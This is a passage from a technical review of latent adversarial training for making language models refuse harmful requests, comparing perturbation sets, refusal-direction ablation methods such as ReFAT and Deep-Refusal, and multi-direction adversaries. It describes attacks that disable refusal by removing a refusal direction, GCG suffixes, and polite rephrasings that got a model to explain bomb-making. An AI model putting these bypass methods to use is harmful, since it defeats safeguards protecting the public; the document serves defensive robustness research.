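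With the gradient (0, 1), whitening weakens the adversary instead, and the penalty falls from 1 to 0.32. The comparison also depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the ellipse has to fit inside the ball, $\rho$ is 0.1, and the penalty for the gradient (1, 1) is 1.00, compared with 1.41 for the ball.

The search is as easy as with a ball, because the program looks for a vector $z$ of length at most $\rho$ and the projection only has to shorten $z$. The perturbation added to the activations is $\delta=\Sigma^{1/2}z$. But whitening changes the path of the search. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $\Sigma^{1/2}v$, which is (10, 1) in the example, so even the first step goes mostly along the high-variance axis. If the search stops early, the perturbations it finds will favour that axis even more than the shape of the set requires.

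Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses whitening to compare directions, not to train against perturbations. It computes each layer's covariance from 600 last-token activations, half from harmful prompts and half from ordinary ones, and adds 0.001 to the variance in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. But 600 samples can show variation in at most 599 directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the other 3,497 would get a standard deviation of about 0.03 regardless of how much activations vary there, and a perturbation set built from this covariance would allow almost no perturbation along them.

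Developers should also leave the first token of each prompt out of the covariance, as they do when they measure the typical norm. If the first token in a 100-token prompt has a norm 100 times that of each other token, its direction accounts for about 99% of the variance, and a whitened adversary would put most of its allowed perturbation in that direction.

### An experiment on unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening while training a model to forget Harry Potter. Their basic method trains Llama-2-7B-chat to predict a version of the books with generic names and details, and to predict the original text badly. Latent adversarial training adds an adversary that perturbs the activations to make the original text likely again. For the whitened version, they ran a principal component analysis on activations from the original and generic texts to find the directions of greatest variance.

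They measured the remaining knowledge with a familiarity score. GPT-4 reads the model's completions and gives full credit for details unique to the books and one-fifth credit for typical themes such as wizards. In different tests, they asked the questions in Spanish, added a jailbreak prompt, or supplied a summary or the opening lines of the first book. The original model scored between 46% and 71% on these tests, and 46.7% on MMLU.

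| Percent | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no adversary | 45.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Main experiment, ball | 43.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Second experiment, no adversary | 43.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Second experiment, whitened set | 44.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

With the ball, adding the adversary reduced familiarity by about two-thirds on the Spanish and summary tests and by half on the jailbreak test. With the whitened set, the reductions were 19%, 8% and 4%, and the last is within the margin of error. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that whitening gave weaker unlearning but a better trade-off with general ability, because adding the adversary raised MMLU by 0.8 points with the whitened set but lowered it by 1.7 with the ball.

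The improvement in the trade-off is doubtful. The two models trained with an adversary had nearly the same final MMLU score, 43.9% and 44.0%, and the one trained with the ball had forgotten more. Whitening looks better only because its baseline was 2.4 points lower. Whitening cannot have caused that, since the baseline has no perturbations. The second experiment also trained rank-64 adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. This restriction may explain the lower baseline and may also have limited what the model could learn from the adversary.

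A whitened set that was too small would produce the same pattern. Unlearning is also a special case. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that it suits whitening particularly well, because the difference between the two texts is exactly what the model should forget. A developer who wants to prevent jailbreaks has no such pair for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Directions with high variance may have little influence

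Whitening allows the largest perturbations in the directions where activations vary most, but those directions may have little effect on the model's output. Quemy added perturbations to GPT-2 small's final layer, each with a length of 5% of the typical activation norm, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. The divergence averaged 0.12 nats along the eight directions with the highest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive.

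This comparison at equal length does not prove that a whitened adversary would be weak, because such an adversary may use much longer perturbations along the high-variance directions. A second result is stronger evidence that it would be weak. Holding GPT-2's activations at their average values along the two directions that contain 90% of the variance did essentially no harm to its predictions on a sample passage. If the natural variation in a direction hardly affects the output, a perturbation of natural size in that direction will probably have little effect too.

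Whether the directions that vary most are also the ones that matter most depends on the model. They roughly coincide in the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models. The perturbation experiment also covers only GPT-2's last layer, while latent adversarial training usually attacks earlier ones. Quemy measured general text prediction, and different directions may control refusal.

### An ellipsoid still contains unnatural states

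Whitening matches the variance of real activations, but real activations do not fill the ellipsoid. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to one prompt's activations has zero probability of exactly producing any other prompt's activations. This is unsurprising because there are only countably many prompts but a continuous range of vectors. The result holds for a ball, an ellipsoid or any other solid shape, so exact matching is too strict a test for choosing between them. A more useful test is whether the later layers process the perturbed activation as they would a natural one.

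*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares real activations with artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Over a few layers, the norms of real activations usually grew moderately, whereas those of artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer for each model, comparing the norm growth of a random real activation and a random artificial one correctly identified the real one 96.5% of the time in Qwen, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo. The covariance therefore leaves out much of what makes an activation natural.

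The norm growth of artificial activations gradually approached that of real ones over further layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. If they are right, some unnatural perturbations in a ball are harmless because later layers correct them. An adversary that follows the gradient will tend to move away from these and toward perturbations that later layers don't undo.

Other methods try to follow the curved region where natural activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that, in simple addition with concepts such as weekdays, moving activations along a fitted curve gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than moving them in a straight line. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations. After steering, it adds noise to the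 changed activation and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, which moves the activation back towards natural ones while keeping most of the intended change. Both papers study steering. Using the diffusion model in latent adversarial training would probably require running it repeatedly during each search, which would make training much slower.

### Sets built from examples

Researchers in robust optimization often build uncertainty sets from recorded cases. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets* (Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compares several such sets. One is the convex hull of the cases. Another is a box that runs from each parameter's lowest recorded value to its highest. A third is a box built the same way along the principal components, so its sides tilt to follow the correlations between parameters. A fourth is the intersection of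 the two boxes.

In one test, the solver had to choose the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. The weights were uncertain and correlated in pairs, and each set came from 10,000 sampled cases. A higher packed value means a less conservative solution.

| Set | Value, correlation −0.8 | Seconds | Value, no correlation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 7,134 | 747 | 7,040 | 742 |
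| Ordinary box | 6,249 | 0.1 | 6,200 | 0.1 |
| Principal-component box | 6,468 | 548 | 6,133 | 54 |
| Overlap of the two boxes | 6,570 | 86 | 6,256 | 38 |

The hull was the least conservative and the slowest. The principal-component box was less conservative than the ordinary box when correlations were strong and negative, but slightly more conservative when there was no correlation. Shaping a set by the covariance therefore doesn't always make it less conservative.

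Cheramin and colleagues also allow variation only along the leading principal directions and fix the rest at their midpoints. On a power-grid problem with 48 uncertain demands, keeping 36 directions cut the solving time from 73 seconds to 3 and the worst-case cost from $13.7 million to $12.8 million. The cost is lower because the smaller set leaves out some possible demands. Fixing the low-variance directions is risky for activations because in GPT-2 those directions carry most of the information.

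They also give a bound on how many samples the principal-component box needs. In 4,096 dimensions, it needs about 259,000 independent samples to contain 95% of new cases with 99% confidence. Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, so the samples would have to come from many prompts. A linear constraint does not need this coverage, but a developer who cannot rely on linearity may want it.

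For images, researchers have gone further and trained a network to produce the set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of a clean image and a corrupted version of it, for example with fog or blur. Their generator $g$ turns a clean image $x$ and a short code $z$ into a corrupted image, and the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal S(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

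The adversary still searches a ball, but in the space of codes. Wong and Kolter require the set to contain a close approximation of each real corrupted image, and prove that a generator of their type meets this requirement if its training loss is low enough. To choose the radius, they encode real corruptions and take a percentile of the code lengths. The median gives a radius of 3.9.

At that radius, a classifier trained against the learned set was 66% accurate under attack, compared with 48% for one trained on an L2 ball and 51% for one trained on an L∞ ball. The attacks came from the learned set, which favours the first classifier. Without an adversary, it scored 90% on three kinds of corruption absent from its training, while the L2 and L∞ classifiers scored 83% and 80%. But its training had covered twelve other kinds of corruption, and theirs had covered none. Training on random samples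 from the learned set also gave 90%, so most of that gain came from the examples rather than the search for the worst case.

A perturbation generator for language models could learn from pairs of a harmful request and a successful jailbreak of it. It would describe the changes that jailbreaks cause better than the covariance of all activations, which mostly reflects differences between unrelated texts. But the generator would learn only from known jailbreaks, and latent adversarial training is meant to protect against unknown ones too.

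An earlier paper on text, *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training in Natural Language Understanding* (Li and Qiu, 2021), kept the ball but replaced a rough limit on the perturbation of a whole text with limits for individual tokens. Its method raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 80.9. The method also introduced a new starting point for the perturbations, so the limits may not explain the whole gain. GLUE also measures ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

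### Perturbations that keep the meaning

A developer can also limit a perturbation's effect instead of its length. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) want models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. Using 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, they found that the paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to lie farther from the original in activation space, though the correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was a modest 0.36.

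Their adversary therefore looks for the longest perturbation that keeps the meaning. Since meaning is hard to measure, they limit the change in the loss on the desired answer $y$:

$$\max_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\mathcal L_\delta(y)-\mathcal L_0(y)|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal L_0$ is the loss without the perturbation and $\mathcal L_\delta$ is the loss with it. Projection does not work for this constraint, so the method subtracts a penalty for violating it. The penalty's weight rises while the perturbation raises the loss by more than the constraint allows, and falls otherwise. The model is then trained to give the desired answer despite the perturbation.

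The constraint does little to limit how long a perturbation can be, because one at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged to first order, whatever its length. This may explain why the perturbations grew at nearly the same rate whether $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The number of search steps probably determines their size.

The results are mixed. A judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. For the worst paraphrase, it preferred Llama-3-8B's answers 1.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.0% after latent adversarial training with a plain ball, and 2.0% with the new method. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.0%, 1.4% and 1.6%. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, removing the constraint reduced the worst-case rate from 5.0% to 1.6%. But the full method, which scored 5.0% there, scored only 2.0% in the main test, so the difference between two runs of the same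 method is almost as large as the effect of the constraint.

The constraint would also defeat the purpose of training against jailbreaks, because it would exclude the perturbations that the model should learn to resist. The desired answer is a refusal, and any perturbation that makes the model comply also sharply raises the loss on that refusal. A developer would need a different way to check that a perturbation preserves the request's meaning, such as testing whether the model can still repeat the request correctly from the perturbed activations.

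### The case for the plain ball

Using the ball requires the fewest assumptions about the direction of an attack. Its shortest axis is longer than that of any other ellipsoid with the same volume. If the developer knows the gradient's length but nothing about its direction, the ball therefore guarantees the largest first-order penalty. In the two-dimensional example, the guaranteed penalty is 1 for the ball and 0.32 for the whitened set.

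This choice is especially important for failures absent from the data. If ordinary text never contains a backdoor's trigger, activations may hardly vary in the direction the trigger moves them. Suppose the estimated standard deviation in that direction is 0.03, and the trigger moves the activation by 5. A ball of radius 6 includes this change, but in the whitened set it counts as more than 150 standard deviations.

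Assogba and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* all use Euclidean length, but none compares it with another measure, so their choice is not evidence that it works better.

A compromise is to whiten partially by adding a constant to the variance in every direction before computing the set. A small constant, such as the 0.001 above, only makes the matrix invertible, while a large one makes the set almost round. The table shows the first-order penalties in the two-dimensional example for sets of equal area, with a constant of 25 in the middle column.

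| Gradient | Ball | Partly whitened | Fully whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.63 | 3.18 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.48 | 3.16 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Partial whitening lets the adversary move further along the high-variance axis than the ball does, and keeps two-thirds of the ball's protection along the other. To test whether this helps a language model, a developer would have to train with each shape using the same adapters, data and number of search steps. The sizes would have to be set so that the adversaries succeed equally often before training. Until someone runs that comparison, the ball is the safer default for attacks of unknown form.

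## Should the adversary use one known direction or many?

When the allowed perturbations form a ball or an ellipsoid, the adversary has to search for a direction to attack. A developer who knows how jailbreaks work inside the model could skip the search and attack only the direction that matters. If the developer doubts that one direction is enough, another option is to train against dozens of different perturbations at once.

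### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the standard recipe for finding such a direction. Average a model's activations over harmful requests, average them over harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If $r$ is this difference of means and $\hat r$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h-\hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

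removes the refusal direction from an activation $h$. With $\hat r=(1,0)$, for example, the activation (8, 5) becomes (0, 5). Chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions complied far more often after this removal at every layer and token. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless instructions.

The result replicates well. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing the refusal direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

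But more than one direction may switch refusal off. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for cones of such directions. A cone contains every non-negatively weighted sum of a few perpendicular vectors. The paper tested each cone by removing 256 directions sampled from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. An adversary limited to the difference of means therefore misses other ways of switching refusal off.

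### Training without the refusal direction

ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. This allows only one perturbation for each activation, so training doesn't have to search for the worst one.

The case for using one known direction is based on how jailbreaks work. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) measured how four kinds of successful attack shift the average activation of a harmful request. In three models, the shifts pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

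Yu and colleagues report that the reset hardly changed scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (7.24 before and 7.07 after on Llama-3-8B), so the model evidently still answered ordinary questions. If the reset had made the model refuse everything, as adding the direction can, the second test would have proved little.

They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and found that refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But random directions are a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear, a direction that does 5% of the worst possible damage would usually outrank all of them. A direction that accounts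 for 30% of the gradient's squared length does 55% of the worst damage, since $\sqrt{0.3}=0.55$, and a high ranking is consistent with either case.

ReFAT removes the direction on half of the harmful training examples and on none of the harmless ones. Because training changes the activations, it recomputes the direction every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This averages 16 extra requests per step, which at a batch size of 32 adds half a forward pass and no backward pass. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step for ReFAT, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training with a gradient search.

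Removing the refusal direction can mean several things. Suppose harmful requests average 9 along this direction, harmless requests average 3, and one harmful request is at 11.

| Operation | New value |
|---|---|
| Set the component to zero | 0 |
| Set it to the harmless average | 3 |
| Subtract the difference of means | 5 |

When Yu and colleagues attack a finished model, they set the component to its harmless average, because zero is an unnatural value in Llama-3-8B and setting the component to zero made that model perform worse. Their training formula instead subtracts the difference of means. Each layer passes on most of what it receives, so if the formula is taken literally, subtracting 6 at every layer from the eighth up would push the component far below zero. Setting the component to a fixed value at every layer avoids this problem. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which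 operation the code performs.

After ReFAT, removing the refusal direction made Llama-3-8B give harmful answers 10% of the time, down from 53%. Other attacks still sometimes succeeded, and some of the successful GCG suffixes made the model answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suspect that a single direction computed from standard English requests covers such cases poorly.

### One direction removed at random places

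Deep-Refusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removes a single refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It computes the direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it selects each layer with probability $p$, then each token within a selected layer with probability $p$, and sets the activation's component along the direction to zero at the selected tokens. At $p=0.5$, this affects, on average, a quarter of all layer-token positions. Later layers can restore the direction, and training rewards them for doing so. The method also starts some answers with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, so that the model learns to refuse partway through.

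Xie and colleagues varied $p$ on Llama-3-8B:

| $p$ | Positions affected | Harmful answers after removing the direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Almost all the protection appears as $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and raising it further mostly increases over-refusal. So $p$ plays much the same role as a radius.

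Xie and colleagues attacked the trained Llama-3-8B with refusal directions built in other ways, which the model had never trained against. On the original model, removing directions chosen to be orthogonal to one another had worked 91% of the time, and removing directions chosen to act independently had worked 47% of the time. Surprisingly, neither attack worked at all after training. This result comes from a single model, but it is the best evidence that one direction can be enough, at least against attacks that switch refusal off directly.

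Two variants of Deep-Refusal failed. Attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 77% of the time when each layer used its own direction, and 76% of the time when the direction was recomputed during training. ReFAT does both, yet it worked on the same model. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. The tests may also explain part of the conflict, because each paper attacks with a version of removal close to the one it trains on. Deep-Refusal trains and tests with one global direction, which puts variants trained on other directions at a disadvantage.

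### Removing only some coordinates

LATPC, the method Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, subtracts 0.6 times the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, but only in the 30% of coordinates where that difference varies least. Its published procedure does not search for a fixed harmful answer, so it is closer to ReFAT than to the methods that do, although Chen and colleagues group it with them.

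Low variance is a doubtful sign of importance. Suppose the difference in one coordinate averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and in another it averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule ranks the second coordinate as more important, although the first separates harmful from harmless requests far better. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation would avoid this.

LATPC's results are also weak evidence about the choice of coordinates, because the method adds a correction while the model is in use. This correction moves activations that resemble those of falsely refused requests towards those of harmless requests. Yi and colleagues intended it to reduce over-refusal, but on Llama-3-8B it also cut the success of their strongest attack from 68% to 14%, so most of the protection against that attack came from the correction and not from the perturbations used in training. On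 Mistral-7B, the correction raised that attack's success from 11% to 26%.

### Searching for a fixed harmful answer

Targeted latent adversarial training requires no assumptions about how refusal works. The search can find a different perturbation for every request and token, and it can use directions that a difference of means would not reveal. This flexibility is the strongest argument for the method and the reason it also applies to problems other than refusal.

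A targeted adversary needs a harmful answer for every request. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model fine-tuned to be helpful, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat. An untargeted adversary needs only the refusals. In their comparison on Llama-3-8B, training with an untargeted adversary reduced general performance less than training with a targeted one, but left the model much more vulnerable to GCG and to attacks that write the beginning of its answer.

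Chen and colleagues object that such a search produces only one kind of failure because it always targets the same answer. Their objection concerns the search, not the set of allowed perturbations. A ball of radius 15 contains every perturbation of length 15, including those that would make the model role-play or answer in code. If a model refused under every perturbation in the ball, a list of directions would be unnecessary. But the search returns only one perturbation per request, the one that makes a particular answer likely, so the model never trains on the others.

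The ball also excludes some attacks on the refusal direction. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, at a few layers, whereas removing the direction affects every layer and the answer tokens too. That may be why their released Llama-3-8B gains little protection against removal. Xie and colleagues broke it with removal 91% of the time, against 92.5% for the original model, and Yu and colleagues did so 45% of the time, against 53%. The two papers use different versions of removal and different judges, so only the comparisons within each paper mean much.

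### What latent adversarial training does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that a free search concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-chat. One might have expected it to spread refusal over many directions, so that removing any single one could not disable it.

They compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions. During fine-tuning, an untargeted adversary perturbed the embeddings of one version and the layer 4 activations of the other (latent adversarial training). For 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, they computed the difference in activations at layer 14 and split these differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. The first two components explained 49% and 5% in the original model, 44% and 5% after training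 on perturbed embeddings, and 54% and 20% after latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training had therefore made refusal more concentrated, in two directions rather than one.

Abbas and colleagues then removed refusal directions from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

| Refusals after removing the direction taken from | the model itself | the original model | the latent-trained model |
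|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training looks worst in the first column, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that it makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction. The evidence that it is more vulnerable than the original model is thin, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7–20.1% and 16.9–23.9%). In each of the other two columns, all the models face the same attack, and the latent-trained model refuses most often, though its lead over the embedding-trained model is small when the attack uses the original model's direction.

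More notably, the direction taken from the latent-trained model (last column) does the most damage to all three models. Training seems to have made refusal somewhat more robust but also easier to locate, which would help an attacker who can edit activations but may not help one who can only write prompts.

Developers who test a model by removing its refusal direction should therefore recompute that direction after training. Removing the original model's direction instead would have given a refusal rate of 26% rather than 17%. The gap can be much larger. After Deep-Refusal training, the attack never worked on Llama-2-7B when Xie and colleagues removed the old direction, but it worked 37% of the time when they removed the recomputed one.

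Abbas and colleagues studied one model and an untargeted adversary at one layer. A targeted adversary at several layers might reorganize refusal differently.

### Learning many directions together

Chen and colleagues want the adversary to cause many kinds of failure without needing any harmful answers. Their program learns $K$ unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$. For each one, it adds $\lambda v_k$ to every token at layer 10 and records the resulting change in the activations at layer 20. The average change over a batch of harmful requests, $c_k$, becomes a column of a matrix $C$. The program adjusts all the directions together to maximize the nuclear norm of $C$.

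The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend along a set of perpendicular axes. If all the columns point the same way, only one singular value is above zero. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The table compares both norms for two shifts.

| Two shifts | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
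|---|---|---|---|
| Length 3, same direction | 4.24 and 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Length 3, 60 degrees apart | 3.67 and 2.12 | 5.80 | 4.24 |
| Length 3, perpendicular | 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.24 |
| Length 6, perpendicular | 6 and 6 | 12 | 8.49 |

Longer shifts raise both norms, but only the nuclear norm rises when the shifts point in different directions. For 64 shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is 8 if they are all the same and 64 if they are all perpendicular, so identical shifts would have to be eight times as long to match perpendicular ones. Most of the increase comes well before the shifts are perpendicular. Two shifts 60 degrees apart have 97% of the nuclear norm of two perpendicular shifts of the same length.

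Averaging over requests also forces the adversary to find directions that have similar effects on different requests, because a direction that moves one request by 3 and another by −3 has an average shift of zero. Finding such directions gets harder as the batch grows. In Chen and colleagues' tests, batches of eight gave the most robust model.

A gradient step taken directly on $C$ increases every positive singular value by the same amount, which evens them out. Chen and colleagues measure the evenness by the effective rank,

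$$\frac{(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

which is 1 if one singular value dominates completely and $K$ if all $K$ are equal. Singular values of 4 and 1 give 1.47. Adding 1 to each gives 5 and 2, and the effective rank rises to 1.69.

The program can't adjust $C$ directly, though. It adjusts the directions at layer 10, which ten layers of a nonlinear network turn into shifts. Chen and colleagues therefore tracked the answers over the search with $K=64$, scoring their harmfulness with StrongREJECT and their variety with semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, a program groups the answers to a request by meaning and takes the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

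| Search step | Effective rank | Mean harmfulness | Share of answers that are harmful | Entropy of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.4 | 0.11 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 0.56 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 0.54 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 0.52 | 67% | 0.70 |

The effective rank ends lower than it began. Random perpendicular directions already cause varied shifts, but most of these are harmless. The search trades some of this variety for strength, losing most of it in the first step and then recovering part of it. The trace is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't prove that the nuclear norm causes the recovery, because Chen and colleagues compared the nuclear and Frobenius norms only on a matrix they could adjust freely. Harmfulness peaks at step 2, so a developer with limited computing time could probably stop well before step 9.

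Varied shifts also don't guarantee equally varied answers. The 64 directions have an effective rank of 42, but the answers have an entropy of 0.70, which corresponds to about two equally common meanings per request if the entropies use natural logarithms. The grouping of answers by meaning may be coarse, and Chen and colleagues do show directions that lead to role-play, code, other languages and plain compliance. Still, there are far fewer distinct failures than directions.

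### How many directions are enough?

Chen and colleagues tested the value of variety by training Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

- with no adversary;
- with one direction per round, optimized towards a fixed harmful answer;
- with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions;
- with all 512.

The model trained without an adversary fitted its training data fastest and was the most vulnerable. Training against one direction helped, but the model was still clearly less robust than one trained against 64. Training against all 512 directions was no better than training against the selected 64. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of the directions rather than their number.

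The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using more directions, because going from one direction to 64 also changes the adversary's objective from making a given answer likely to causing a large shift at layer 20. The improvement could come from the new objective alone. A fairer comparison would use the new objective with $K=1$, where the nuclear norm is the length of the shift. Separating the effect of variety from that of number would also require a test with 64 similar directions, or 64 picked at random from the 512. If a random 64 did as well as the most dissimilar 64, selecting for variety would be unnecessary.

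One of the two measures of vulnerability also favours the larger sets, because it is the model's average loss on refusals under all 512 directions, and one of the models trained on those same directions. The StrongREJECT scores are more informative and show the same ranking.

A separate sweep keeps the objective fixed and varies only $K$. Increasing $K$ from 16 to 64 directions made the trained model much more resistant to jailbreaks. Increasing it from 64 to 512 improved resistance only slightly, while over-refusal rose a little and instruction following got slightly worse. This is better evidence that the number of directions matters, but the sweep starts at 16, so it doesn't show how much the first few contribute.

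### What does each adversary cost?

Chen and colleagues count the passes through the model needed to construct one perturbation. A search of $T$ steps needs $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes, and if it produces $K$ perturbations, they divide the number of passes by $K$.

| Method | Passes per perturbation, $T=10$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | 20 | 0.85 s |
| ReFAT | 1 | 0.24 s |
| 64 directions together | 0.31 | 0.012 s |

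The last row counts a pass with 64 perturbations as one pass, although it processes 64 times as many activations and needs roughly 64 times the activation memory. All 64 together take about 0.77 seconds, close to the time for one targeted perturbation. Part of the saving may come from the objective, since measuring shifts at layer 20 doesn't require running the layers above it.

The compute needed to find each perturbation is a poor predictor of the compute needed to train a robust model. ReFAT computes one direction and uses it on every harmful request for four training steps. With 64 directions, the model must still learn to refuse under each of them, and those updates take the same compute however little was spent finding the directions. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal are much easier to run on hardware with little memory.

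### Is the number of directions a budget?

Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted set lets at most $\Gamma$ of $L$ unknowns deviate at the same time. The number of directions $K$ corresponds to $L$, not to the budget $\Gamma$, because it sets how many directions are available. Chen and colleagues' adversary uses only one of them at a time, however large $K$ is.

Suppose that adding $\lambda v_k$ raises the loss by 6, 3 and 2 for three directions. If the adversary may use only one direction at a time, the worst case is an increase of 6, and adding a fourth direction that raises the loss by 1 doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues average the training loss over the directions, so they guard against less than this worst case. The average increase for the first three directions is 3.7, and including the fourth lowers it to 3. This dilution may be one reason why using 512 directions improves so little on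 using 64. Zhang and colleagues reweight training examples, and the same method could be applied to directions so that the most damaging ones count most.

A real budget would let the adversary combine several directions, but the lengths of the perturbations would then need adjusting. Four perpendicular perturbations of length 15 add up to one of length 30, and Chen and colleagues found that strengths above 15 made the answers less harmful. Each of the four would have to be shortened to 7.5 to keep the total length at 15.

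Even then, the theory's guarantees would not carry over, because effects in a network do not simply add up and attackers do not make independent random errors. The most damaging pair of directions need not even include the most damaging single one. It is a coincidence that robustness levels off near 64 directions in a model with 3,584 dimensions, whose square root is about 60. The budget in the theory's probability bounds also grows with the square root of the number of unknowns, but it limits how many of them deviate together.

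Deep-Refusal can similarly be read as setting a budget on the number of layers where the direction is removed. The number of layers is a poor measure of the attack's strength, because the effects of removing the direction at different layers are not additive. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removing the direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so one removal in the right place can do as much damage as removal everywhere.

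## Around which prompts, and at which layers and tokens, should perturbations apply?

Models trained for robustness can refuse a request or answer it depending on how politely it is phrased. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) noticed that their own models and a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 refused requests phrased like "Tell me" but answered ones phrased more like "Could you please". The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Public collections of harmful requests consist largely of commands, so the models had trained on few harmful requests phrased any other way.

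### Why a larger radius does not replace missing prompts

Every perturbation starts from the activations of a training prompt. With training prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the adversary can therefore reach only

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\big\{f_\theta(x_i)+\delta:\ \delta\in\mathcal U(x_i)\big\}$$

which is a collection of neighbourhoods. Strictly speaking, a polite request is not even in the neighbourhood of the corresponding command, because it has more tokens and a perturbation changes the vectors of existing tokens without adding any. Protection may still carry over if the upper layers respond to both requests in a similar way, but nothing in the perturbation set guarantees this.

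Suppose one number describes an activation. Harmful commands lie at 0, polite harmful requests at 20, and some harmless requests at 12. A developer who trains only on the commands needs a perturbation radius of 20 to reach the polite harmful requests, which also trains the model to refuse the harmless ones. If the developer trains on both kinds of harmful prompt, a radius of 6 covers both without reaching the harmless requests.

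### Writing prompts with a diffusion model

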